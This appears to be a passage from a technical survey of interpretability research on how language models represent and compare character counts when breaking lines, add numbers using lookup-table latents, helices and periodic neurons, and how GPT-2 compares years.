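A small example shows how a shortage of dimensions produces the ringing on the count curve. Suppose we want 150 vectors, arranged in a circle for simplicity, such that each one resembles its immediate neighbours and is at right angles to all the others. In 150 dimensions this is easy. If we have only five, the best approximation keeps the constant part of the desired similarity and its two longest waves. When the desired peak is narrow, these parts are almost equally strong, and the similarity between two vectors an angle Δ apart is roughly

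(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

This equals 1 when Δ is zero, falls to 0 at 72 degrees and to about −0.25 at 108, returns to 0 at 144, and reaches 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. A vector is therefore more similar to the one directly opposite than to one at 108 degrees, although the target similarity is zero in both cases. The same effect occurs in audio, where filtering out the high frequencies of a sharp click produces oscillations around it.

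Gurnee and colleagues also obtained ringing from a simulation with no waves built into it. They placed 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve, and the curve rippled more when they narrowed the zone of attraction or added dimensions.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) later derived such ripples from the statistics of text. How often two months or two years occur together in text depends mostly on the interval between them. The paper proves that simple word-embedding models trained on such statistics arrange the words along a curve made of waves, with the shorter waves producing the ripples. The proof doesn't directly cover character counts, because they aren't words with their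 own co-occurrence statistics, but it makes the general explanation more plausible.

The waves matter for computation because they allow a model to shift the whole curve at once. Suppose that the six dimensions form three planes, and that the point for count n is

(cos ωn, sin ωn, cos 2ωn, sin 2ωn, cos 3ωn, sin 3ωn)

If 150 counts fill a full circle, ω is 2.4 degrees. Rotating the first plane by 24 degrees, the second by 48 and the third by 72 moves every point forward by 10 characters. These angles don't depend on n, so the same matrix turns 42 into 52 and 90 into 100. Most paths that curve strongly lack this property, including the ones in the simulation. The real curve comes close to having it. Waves of this kind explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which are the best possible choice. Part of the gap arises because the real curve stretches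 at higher counts, which pure waves can't reproduce.

### The twist

The model has to compare the count, held on the current token, with the line width, held on earlier newline tokens, and this requires attention. Gurnee and colleagues used the graph to identify a head that activates the boundary-detecting latents, which they called a boundary head.

They already had a probe vector for each count, and they trained another 150 for the line widths. In the residual stream, the vector for count i is most similar to the vector for width k when i equals k, but even then the cosine similarity is only about 0.25, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 75 degrees. They then multiplied the count vectors by the head's query matrix and the width vectors by its key matrix, which is how the head itself transforms its inputs before comparing them. The maximum similarity rose to almost 1, and it now occurred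 where the count was slightly smaller than the width:

k = i + ε

The head aligns one curve with the other, with a small offset ε, so it attends strongly to the newline when the line is a few characters short of its limit. The same matrices do this for a line of 50 characters and for a line of 140. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no structure between the two sets of vectors, so not every pair of attention matrices produces this alignment.

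This is the strongest evidence for the geometric interpretation, because it comes from the weights and covers many widths. Unrelated rules could have had a different offset for each range of widths, or an alignment that worked only for common widths. Ringing carries over to the comparison, so some wrong combinations of count and width also get raised scores. This does little harm because the softmax disproportionately favours the highest scores.

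Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, later found similarly aligned curves in a second model, in three heads of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how much of a sentence or string remains.

### Why one dimension is not enough

It may seem wasteful to spend six dimensions on a single number. Suppose instead that the model stored the count as a distance i along one direction and the width as a distance k along another. A linear map can stretch these codes or turn them to face a different way, but it can't rotate one count into another. The attention score would then be

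s = c · i · k

for some constant c. With c set to 1, a count of 42 on a 50-character line scores 2,100. So does a count of 14 on a 150-character line, although the first line has 8 characters left and the second has 136. The score just grows with both numbers, and no threshold on it separates lines that are nearly full from lines that are not.

This argument assumes that the score is only the product of the two codes. If the tokens also carried suitable constants, the score could include separate terms in i and k, and therefore their difference. A head could also copy the width to the current token, where an MLP could do the subtraction. A one-dimensional code therefore rules out the twist, but not every way of comparing two numbers.

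The more general difficulty is that high counts are hard to tell apart along a ray. If each additional character moves the activation by the same distance, count 150 lies 150 times as far out as count 1. The model also rescales the residual stream before each sublayer, which brings high counts closer together. Suppose the rest of the residual stream has length 10 and each character adds 1 at right angles to it. After rescaling, the step from count 1 to count 2 turns the vector by 5.6 degrees, while the step from 149 to 150 turns it by less than 0.03 degrees. The model would have to detect that tiny difference when one character decides whether a word fits.

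On a curve that bends, the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in different directions. If the 150 counts fill a circle, each count is 2.4 degrees from its neighbours. Adding the two faster planes from the earlier example, with equal strength, increases this angle to about 5.2 degrees, so the dimensions beyond the second move neighbouring counts further apart.

### Why there are several boundary heads

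The output of a single boundary head can correspond to more than one distance from the line limit. When the head attends to the newline, it adds a fixed kind of signal to the current token, and only the signal's strength varies. The signal strengthens as the limit approaches, peaks at a certain distance from it, and then weakens. The first head in the study therefore produces much the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17.

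The model has other boundary heads in the same layer, with different offsets. The first head's output changes most with 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remaining, the second's with 10 to 20, and the third's with 5 to 15, so where one output is nearly constant, another is changing. Each head's output lies close to a straight line, but their sum traces a two-dimensional curve with the distances evenly spaced along it. Two dimensions hold 92% of the variance. This is fewer dimensions than the count needs, presumably because the analysis covers a shorter range (fewer than 40 characters remaining).

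Gurnee and colleagues found one boundary head and predicted that there must be others, because one head that only strengthens or weakens a signal can't produce a curved output. Similar sets of about three heads occur in several layers.

They repeated their two earlier experiments on this two-dimensional space. Removing it mainly damaged newline prediction. Replacing its value with the average for a different distance changed the probability of a newline after "called", where the completion "aluminum." needs ten characters, including the space and full stop. The model thus uses the estimated distance as well as the underlying count.

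The boundary heads also complicate any claim that tiling is only a product of the dictionary, because they are parts of the model and cover overlapping ranges of distances, much like latents. The geometric account of this step needs several twists, and the model itself divides the range among them.

### Pairs of latents or one twist

We can describe the boundary step in terms of latents, where a head's score is a sum over pairs of a count latent on the current token and a width latent on the newline. We can also describe it in terms of curves, where the head matches count i with width i + ε.

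| | Pairs of latents | Twist |
|---|---|---|
| Current count | Two or three of the ten count latents | A point on the count curve |
| Line width | A few width latents on the newline | A point on the width curve |
| One prompt with short lines | Several pairs, the largest joining counts of 35–50 to widths of 40–60 | A count slightly below the width, so a high score |
| A document with 100-character lines | Other latents and other pairs | The same map and the same offset |
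| A second boundary head | A new weight for every pair | A different offset |

The largest pair in the table is the one that first appeared in the QK attributions. The midpoints of its two ranges differ by 7.5 characters, which is roughly the number of characters remaining on the line in the aluminum prompt. But the ranges are 15 and 20 characters wide, so the pair also covers a count of 50 on a 40-character line, which can't occur, and a count of 35 on a 60-character line, which is 25 characters short of the limit. A precise estimate of the characters remaining therefore has to depend on the other active pairs and their strengths as well.

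To cover all widths, a latent-level account requires the weight of every pair of latents. If ten latents also tiled the width, there would be 100 weights for each head, or 300 for three heads. A general linear map between two six-dimensional spaces takes 36 numbers, and if the curves were perfect waves, one offset would determine all 36. More usefully, an analyst who knows the offset can predict the weight of a pair that was never active on the prompts studied.

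The twist is an incomplete description. A constant offset is only an approximation because the real curve stretches. The curve is also an average over all lines with the same count, so it omits anything that depends on the combination of count and width. Some count latents depend on that combination, such as the one that is more active near the limit. If those latents affect the boundary heads, the effect could appear in a list of pairs but not in the average curve. The two accounts are equivalent only if we ignore what each approximation discards, though Gurnee and colleagues regard them as dual views of one object.

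### Deciding whether the word fits

The last comparison, between the number of characters remaining, i, and the length of the next token, j, works differently. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations about 90% of the way through the model for each value of i and for each value of j, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and each traces a curve that doesn't bend very much.

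Storing i and j in perpendicular subspaces makes the decision easy. If i is on the horizontal axis of a graph and j is on the vertical axis, every combination has its own point. The word is too long wherever j is greater than i, and a straight line separates those points from the rest. On the aluminum prompt, i is 8 and j is 9, counting the space, so the point falls on the side where the model should break the line. For "tin", j is 4, so the point falls on the other side. If the model had stored both numbers along the same direction, they would have added together, and many different combinations would have shared a point.

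In three dimensions the boundary is a plane. Gurnee and colleagues derived this plane from the averages, and it separated real tokens with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen token that should precede a newline scored higher than a randomly chosen token that should not in 91% of cases. The remaining errors come partly from the plane and partly from calculating j with the true next word, which the model has to guess.

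This result is more tentative than the twist. A plane that sorts the tokens well may not be the one the model uses, and Gurnee and colleagues think the model must have further machinery for multi-token words. Here too, the operation resembles a subtraction followed by a threshold, without rotation. With only 15 values on each side, a slightly bent line may give enough resolution.

The break predictors are consistent with this, since they are active on one side of the boundary. Some of them also lower the scores of long tokens in general. This is useful if the model is wrong about the next word, because whatever comes next still has to be short enough. A more thorough method would give the newline the probability of every word that doesn't fit. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't appear to do this, since its predictions at the end of a line differ considerably from its predictions for the same text without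 newlines.

### How the heads count, and how to mislead them

Computing the count is the most complicated part of the mechanism. Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the computation, and they affect the count representation about four times as much as the MLPs do. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across layers 0 and 1 predict it with an R² of 0.97.

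Each of these heads makes a rough estimate of the count. For about the first four tokens of a line, one of them attends only to the preceding newline and adds evidence for counts of 5 to 20 and against counts of 30 to 80. After that it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, and once it no longer attends to the newline, it adds evidence for a count of about 40, the total length of eight average tokens. It shifts the estimate down if the tokens it attends to are short and up if they are long. Other heads do the same with different starting points.

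In layer 0, each head's output lies close to a straight ray, and the outputs form a curve only when summed. The layer 1 heads receive this sum as a first estimate, along with the token lengths, and refine it. The twist is a single transformation that replaces all the pairs of latents, but the heads have no such replacement. The result can be described as a curve, but explaining how it arises requires going through the heads.

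These heads depend on finding the newline where a line begins, which suggests a way to disrupt them. Gurnee and colleagues examined the important counting heads in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list changes to source code, heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attend to the string "@@" instead. This makes sense because "@@" is a delimiter in diffs, and the count may need to start somewhere other than the newline. They then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such function, without changing the line length. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the newline, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

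As a control, the researchers inserted 180 different two-character strings in the same positions. Most moderately lowered the probability of a newline but left the newline as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly delimiters or fragments of code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Strings that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from its usual targets also tended to affect the prediction more. The illusion also occurs when the model is asked directly which of two pieces of text is shorter, with the options in either order.

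The experiment is persuasive evidence for the account of how the heads find the start of a line, because the researchers predicted a failure from what the heads do, and the failure occurred. But the prediction does not depend on the shape of the curve or the twist. A model that looked up its answer from ranges of counts and widths would be just as vulnerable to a wrong measurement.

### What remains unexplained

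The largest gap is that Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into one line width. The model seems to measure each earlier line much as it measures the current one, with a partly different set of heads. It might then take the longest line so far, or a weighted average that favours recent lines. These methods would give different widths in a document with a few short lines, or one whose width changes halfway through.

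"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" doesn't explain how the model allows for uncertainty in its count, or what it does when several next words of different lengths are plausible. It also doesn't examine special cases such as footnote commands and web links, where the characters in the source differ from those on the printed page. It describes the choice of "aluminum" itself using latents alone, without a geometric description.

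## Is addition done by lookup tables or by rotating a helix?

To add, a model has to combine two quantities into a third, not just compare them as it does when breaking lines. Researchers have given three accounts of how language models add small numbers. Ameisen and colleagues traced a sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku and found latents that resemble entries in an addition table. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that three open models place numbers on a helix and add by rotating it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics" in single neurons rather than a general algorithm.

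The choice of models can't explain the whole disagreement. The helix study and the heuristics study both use GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and each includes a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. But one team studied the latents of a transcoder, another the geometry of the residual stream, and the third the model's own neurons.

### The graph for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it correctly completes with 95. In the attribution graph, parallel paths separately compute the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. This differs from the method taught in school, where one adds the last digits and carries the 1.

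On the last-digit path, latents for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a latent labelled "_6 + _9", where the underscores stand for any digits. This latent then activates latents for sums ending in 5. On two less precise paths, latents for the approximate size of each number lead to latents for a sum near 92. The paths together activate latents for sums ending in 95, which raise the score of the answer. The estimate of 92 is wrong, but it only has to be closer to 95 than to 85 or 105, the neighbouring numbers that end in 5.

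Ameisen and colleagues call "_6 + _9" a lookup table latent. It is more general than a memorised sum, because it is active for both 16 + 29 and 36 + 59. It is even active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, where the model has to predict the year 1995.

To test the paths, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of latents by reversing the sign of their activations. Suppressing the latents for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9, as if it had used the 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" latents spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, and suppressing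 the size latents on the inputs did not affect the last-digit path.

These results are good evidence that the model handles size and last digit separately, but weaker evidence about what happens within each path. Because attention patterns were frozen, suppressing a latent almost has to affect the latents it feeds directly in the way the graph predicts, so only the effects further downstream test the graph. Corrupting the 6 would also cause errors in a model that computed the last digit by rotating through ten positions, so such errors don't distinguish rotation from a lookup table.

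### How the researchers mislabelled latents

Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can test every relevant input. For each latent, Ameisen and colleagues drew a grid with one cell for each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and coloured each cell by the latent's activation on the equals sign. A horizontal or vertical stripe means the latent depends on one of the two numbers. A diagonal stripe means it depends on the sum, and a regular grid of dots means it depends on both last digits.

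The plots revealed many mistakes in the labels that the researchers had assigned from ordinary text examples. They had taken a "_6 + _9" latent for a general "sum ends in 5" latent, which is an easy mistake because the number that follows tends to end in 5 wherever this latent is active. The difference shows up only in sums such as 47 + 28, which also ends in 5 but doesn't activate the latent. The researchers also struggled to tell apart approximate-size latents of different widths. They couldn't tell whether some latents responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were just common in the data.

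The first mistake matters most because it labels a lookup latent as a sum latent. With that label, the model would have appeared in the graph to recognise sums ending in 5 directly, and nobody would have noticed the intermediate step. Most topics don't allow a complete grid of inputs, so their graphs presumably contain more errors of this kind. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point about the many slightly different latents involved in refusing a request.

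### Why no latent can recognise a sum in one step

A latent's preactivation is a weighted sum of its inputs. If information about the two numbers x and y arrives separately, the preactivation has the form

p(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c

where u and v can be any functions and c is a constant. Suppose we want a latent that is active whenever the sum is 5. It has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

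p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4) + 2c = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

If both preactivations on the left are above the latent's threshold t, the total on each side is above 2t, so at least one of the two on the right must also be above t. The latent is therefore also active for 1 + 3 = 4 or for 2 + 4 = 6. Ameisen and colleagues call this the "parallelogram constraint" because the four pairs are the corners of a parallelogram on the grid.

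The argument works for any two different pairs with the same sum, since swapping their second numbers always changes both sums. It also works for last digits, so a latent that is active for _6 + _9 and _7 + _8 must also be active for _6 + _8 or _7 + _9. In the first step, a latent that responds to only one sum can therefore respond to only one pair. Even 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 count as two pairs, so a latent that responds to both of them and to no other sum must use the output of an earlier step.

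The alternative is a latent that responds to too many sums. If u(x) = x and v(y) = y, the preactivation is x + y, and with a suitable threshold the latent is active whenever the sum is at least 5. A later latent could then recognise exactly 5 by subtracting "at least 6" from "at least 5". So the constraint forces some intermediate step, though not necessarily a table of pairs. But the sparsity penalty discourages latents like "at least 5", which is active on nearly every addition problem, and favours narrow ones like "_6 + _9".

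A transcoder has to approximate the MLP with units of this form, so it would need intermediate latents even if the original model added by a perfect rotation. The lookup latents in the graph are therefore weak evidence that the model adds with a lookup table.

The constraint holds exactly only if the rest of the model processes all sums the same way. Attention patterns and normalisation can vary with the numbers, so real latents may deviate slightly from the constraint.

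The later latents recognise sums. To reduce interference, Ameisen and colleagues examined the virtual weights only between latents that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Latents that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from latents for "_6 + _9", "_7 + _8" and other sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues call the circuit a "Graph of Heuristics" because such rules build on one another. Almost no latent represented the full answer until the last layers.

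### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began by studying how models represent numbers. They ran GPT-J on every whole number from 0 to 360 and looked for periodic patterns in the residual stream after the first layer. They found strong patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers from 0 to 99, they also found a direction along which the activations moved roughly in proportion to the number.

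They combined these patterns in one formula:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The nine entries in brackets are the number itself and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The fitted matrix C places them in the residual stream. Each period acts like a dial. The period-10 dial returns to its starting position every ten numbers, so it shows the last digit. The period-100 dial turns once every hundred numbers and shows the approximate size. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 partly because the data supported it and partly because we write numbers in base 10.

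To check whether the model uses this structure, they ran it on one sum and replaced the activation on the first number with the helix approximation of a different number. They then measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. As a baseline, they used PCA (principal component analysis) with nine directions, which adapts to the data and makes no assumption about waves. They repeated this on five other tasks. The figures below show the largest rise at any layer:

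| Task | Actual activation | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix recovers most of the effect of the real activation and beats PCA. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to the numbers in random order, it had no causal effect, so its success isn't just due to the formula's flexibility. But it loses to PCA on three of the five other tasks. One of them, solving x − a = 0, only requires the model to repeat a. So the representation of a number probably contains something the helix misses, and they limit their firm conclusion to addition.

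### The Clock algorithm

Adding a number on a dial means rotating by its angle. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line. On the period-10 dial, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends at 5. On the period-100 dial, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the angles for 36 and 59 add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

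Using several dials helps when the angles are imprecise. An error of 10 degrees moves the reading on the period-100 dial by almost 3, enough to turn 95 into 92, but moves the reading on the period-10 dial by less than a third of a unit. The period-100 dial gives the approximate size and the period-10 dial gives the last digit, much as in the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that their latents show "essentially high- and low-precision versions" of this method.

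This method is called the "Clock" algorithm, after earlier work on small transformers trained on modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced it in GPT-J. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices of both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into a score for the answer. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for a + b reproduced the last token's state better than a 27-dimensional PCA. The sum helix had less causal effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models studied.

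The gap in this account is the addition itself. In the circle example from earlier, the MLP always rotated by the same 30 degrees, which a fixed matrix can do. Here the second number determines the angle, and the standard formula requires multiplication:

cos(a + b) = cos(a) · cos(b) − sin(a) · sin(b)

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use identities like this, but they couldn't isolate the step. Their experiments show that the MLPs take in two helices and output one. An addition table would fit that evidence equally well if its outputs were points on a helix.

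### Rules in single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied the intermediate computation directly in the MLP neurons, without a dictionary. In the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to answer arithmetic prompts correctly. They plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt, a method that Ameisen and colleagues later adopted for latents.

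Many of the plots showed simple rules. One neuron was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers or to particular remainders. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. It used an overlap threshold of 0.6 to compare the prompts that most activated a neuron with the prompts that fitted the rule.

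On this account, when the model is given 226 − 68, several neurons each raise the scores of a different set of numbers. The answer, 158, gets the highest total because it belongs to most of these sets, although no single neuron calculates it. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on prompts that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. Switching off the neurons for all the rules that applied to a given prompt reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply.

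This shows that a dictionary isn't the only source of the table-like pattern. But the model may still use a common operation, because the parallelogram constraint also applies to many neurons. In GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, a neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum, just as a latent does, so it also has to respond either to individual pairs or to a set that is too broad. Either response will look like a partial rule on a plot.

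Neurons that read a helix would also be expected to produce many of these rules. A threshold on a wave with period 2 picks out even numbers, one with period 10 picks out a last digit, and one with period 100 picks out a range. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with waves of this kind in a, b and a + b, plus linear terms. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted values, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. The two descriptions therefore overlap considerably, but the lost 25% could reflect rules that don't come from the helix.

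Nikankin and colleagues think waves are only part of a more complex mechanism. They also point out that the models make mistakes, which a genuine algorithm shouldn't. They compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones. More rules applied to the prompts that the model got wrong, but the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller. These errors don't favour either account, because a rotation with some noise would also give the right answer less support. A slightly wrong angle shifts some of that support to neighbouring answers.

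Such rules also don't seem to be a leftover from early training. In Pythia-6.9B, the final rules appeared gradually, and they already explained most of the arithmetic performance at the earliest checkpoint that had good accuracy. If a general algorithm had replaced memorised rules, we might have expected a sharper change. But neurons that slowly get better at reading and writing a helix could also produce gradual improvement.

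### How a table can perform a rotation

A small construction shows that an addition table and a rotation can be the same thing. Put the last digits on a dial, with digit d at 36d degrees, and give each unit a preferred pair of digits, p and q. If the two numbers end in a and b, its preactivation is

cos(36(a − p)°) + cos(36(b − q)°)

This equals 2 when the digits match the preferred pair and falls to 1.81 when one of them is off by one. With a threshold of 1.9, each unit is active for just one pair. The unit with p = 6 and q = 9 is a "_6 + _9" latent. A hundred units cover every pair of digits. If each unit writes an arrow at 36(p + q) degrees on a second dial, the output always points to the right last digit.

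This network adds with a lookup table, but its output is exactly what the Clock algorithm would produce, so we can't tell which method it uses by measuring only the helices before and after the addition.

The network can be much smaller. Keep only the ten units with p = q and lower the threshold to zero. On 6 + 9, four units are active:

| Preferred pair | Activation | Direction of arrow |
|---|---|---|
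| 6 and 6 | 0.69 | 72° |
| 7 and 7 | 1.12 | 144° |
| 8 and 8 | 1.12 | 216° |
| 9 and 9 | 0.69 | 288° |

The four arrows add up to an arrow at 180 degrees, the position of 5. No single unit stands for 6 + 9 or writes the right answer by itself. The ten units work for all pairs except those whose digits differ by 5, such as 1 and 6. For those pairs the two cosines cancel, so another ten units, whose preferred digits differ by 5, handle them. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention something similar in one-layer transformers that use the "Pizza" algorithm instead of the Clock. In these transformers, an MLP combines many neurons in a form of numerical integration.

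The units in both versions follow the same formula, and one could predict the output of any "_p + _q" unit from a few others. The versions differ in how much their units overlap. The version with twenty units is easier to recognise as a rotation because the result depends on the units' total output, whereas in the version with a hundred, each answer depends on one unit.

A transcoder trained on the smaller network might well learn the larger one. On 6 + 9, nine of the smaller network's twenty units are active, but only one of the larger network's hundred is. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the full table, if the dictionary has room for it. This is another form of tiling. The lookup latents cover combinations of two variables, so they tile a surface instead of the curve tiled by the ten character-count latents, which cover only one variable.

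### Neurons that add angles in Llama

The construction shows only that such a mechanism is possible. The best evidence for one in a real language model comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026). *Arithmetic in the Wild* examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The researchers showed this by taking activations from the middle of the model on this question and inserting them into an ordinary addition problem. In more than 60% of such experiments on months, the model then produced the expected sum or the sum plus 100, here 14 or 114. The model does represent the months on a circle, but it doesn't find the answer by rotating August by half a turn. Even a convincing circle in the activations does not by itself show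 that the model rotates along it.

The addition itself does use circles, though with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, similar to the helix's. Most of the addition happens in the layer 18 MLP, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 important neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead reduced it only to 86%.

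The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period. One neuron in the period-5 group computes two values from its input. On questions about hours, one value responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, and the other to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. On its own, this neuron looks like the entry for 0 + 1 in a table of remainders, but every neuron outputs a vector in the plane for its period, and these vectors add together. On "four hours after 18:00", the summed vectors in the planes for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 pointed close to the positions for 22.

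Both descriptions are accurate here. Plotting one neuron at a time reveals rules, while adding up the neurons' outputs in each plane gives an angle that represents the sum. This also fills part of the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left by showing which neurons turn two numbers into a point on the answer's circles.

The evidence is less clear for ordinary addition than for months and hours. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends on one number and the second reading depends on the other, but only in the tasks about months, weekdays and hours. In ordinary addition, both readings of every neuron depend on both numbers. To change the answer by setting the angles directly, the researchers had to make the arrow in each plane ten times its original length, and the intervention largely failed on some individual prompts. They think they missed some neurons with long periods, because the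 28 neurons alone did worst when both numbers were large.

### How multiplication avoids the constraint

Llama's neurons can take two readings because its MLPs are gated. Such a neuron multiplies one weighted sum by a nonlinear function of another, so the parallelogram constraint doesn't apply to it. The function in Llama is called SiLU, and it turns 1 into 0.73 and −1 into −0.27. Suppose the first reading is 1 if a is even and −1 if a is odd, and the second reading does the same for b. Applying SiLU to the first reading and multiplying by the second gives

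| | b even | b odd |
|---|---|---|
| a even | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| a odd | −0.27 | 0.27 |

The output is positive exactly when the sum is even. A latent can't do this in one step, because if it is active for even + even and odd + odd, it must also be active for at least one mixed case. Feucht and colleagues found two neurons in layer 18 that deal with whether the sum is odd or even, although they divide the cases less neatly than in this example. Switching both off shifted probability from the correct answer to its immediate neighbours.

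A transcoder for a gated MLP may therefore need several lookup latents to reproduce what one neuron does, in which case the extra rules would come from the dictionary. This probably doesn't explain the extra rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the constraint to the model's architecture as well as the transcoder's, which implies that Haiku's own neurons also need intermediate steps.

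### What the helix leaves out

Some latents in the addition graph don't fit the helix. Ameisen and colleagues found one that promotes numbers beginning with 9 and another that mainly promotes numbers beginning with 95, such as 95 and 950 to 959. A single threshold on the helix can't pick out this second group. The circular coordinates repeat every 100, so only the linear one distinguishes 95 from 195, or 950 from 850. If the preactivation rises with the linear coordinate, a unit active for 95 is also active for 195, and if it falls, a unit active for 950 is also active for 850.

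A third latent promotes "simple" numbers, including small ones, multiples of 100 and a few others like 360. These exceptions don't refute the claim that the model adds by rotation. Numbers beginning with 95 are similar in how we write them but not in their value, so the latent for them may have more to do with writing the answer than with calculating it. If so, the helix is an incomplete account of the whole path from question to answer, as the cases where PCA outperforms it also suggest.

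Ameisen and colleagues also concede that their latents may not be the most economical way to divide up the computation. They suspect that some of the less important latents, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, are artefacts of waves in the underlying representation.

The balance between waves and other structure also varies between models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) looked for the directions that control Gemma4-12B-it's answers and found a 22-dimensional subspace in which swapping the activations of two problems usually swapped the answers. The most wave-like half of its directions recovered only 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B.

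Part of the difference may come from how the models write numbers. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, while Gemma writes one digit at a time and has to store the rest. Juan and colleagues found that Gemma holds the full result in directions that barely affect the digit it is about to write. When two answers shared their first digit, swapping these directions left that digit unchanged and changed the next one as expected in 77.6% of cases. They measured this in layer 43 of 48, where the model has probably finished adding, so the result is better evidence about how Gemma stores an answer than about how it calculates one.

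*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when models learn addition from scratch, the way numbers are split into tokens determines whether waves emerge. If an answer takes several tokens, each holding up to three digits, the model has to calculate each part as a remainder after division by 1,000, which produces circular representations. If the whole answer fits in one token, several strategies work, and the representation that emerges can depend on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the model's weights. Two models could therefore give the same answers to every two-digit sum and still add in different ways. Finding similar tables of lookup latents in both wouldn't show which method each uses, because the form of the latents makes such tables likely with either method.

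## Does the same thing happen in other tasks and models?

For line breaking and addition, researchers interpreted the latents while still working out the mechanism. GPT-2 Small, an early 12-layer OpenAI model, offers a cleaner test because its mechanism for picking a year later than a given one was worked out before anyone had trained a sparse dictionary for the task. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced it through the model's own neurons in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*

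### How GPT-2 picks a later year

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. Across 10,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave valid years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

To find the parts responsible, Hanna and colleagues changed the start year to 01 for one component at a time. An important component would then favour years that were too early. They found seven attention heads that copy the start year to the last token and four MLPs in the last four layers that raise the scores of later years. When everything outside this circuit received the year 01, the model kept 89.5% of its preference for valid years.

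Within one of these MLPs, in layer 10, most of the 3,072 neurons had almost no effect. The important ones raise some years and lower others, but none of them can make the comparison alone. If a(y) is a neuron's activation for start year y, and d(z) is its effect on the score of year z per unit of activation, its contribution is

a(y) · d(z)

The start year changes the strength of this contribution but not its shape, whereas the cutoff in the correct shape moves with the start year. The ten most important neurons together make a rough comparison, and the top 100 or 200 make the cutoff sharper.

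### Two ways to build the same comparison

Transcoder latents have the same limitation. To work out what a set of them has to do, we can write the ideal comparison as a table of 100 start years by 100 predicted years, with a 1 wherever the predicted year is later and a 0 elsewhere. Adding a constant to a row doesn't change the model's probabilities, so we subtract each row's average.

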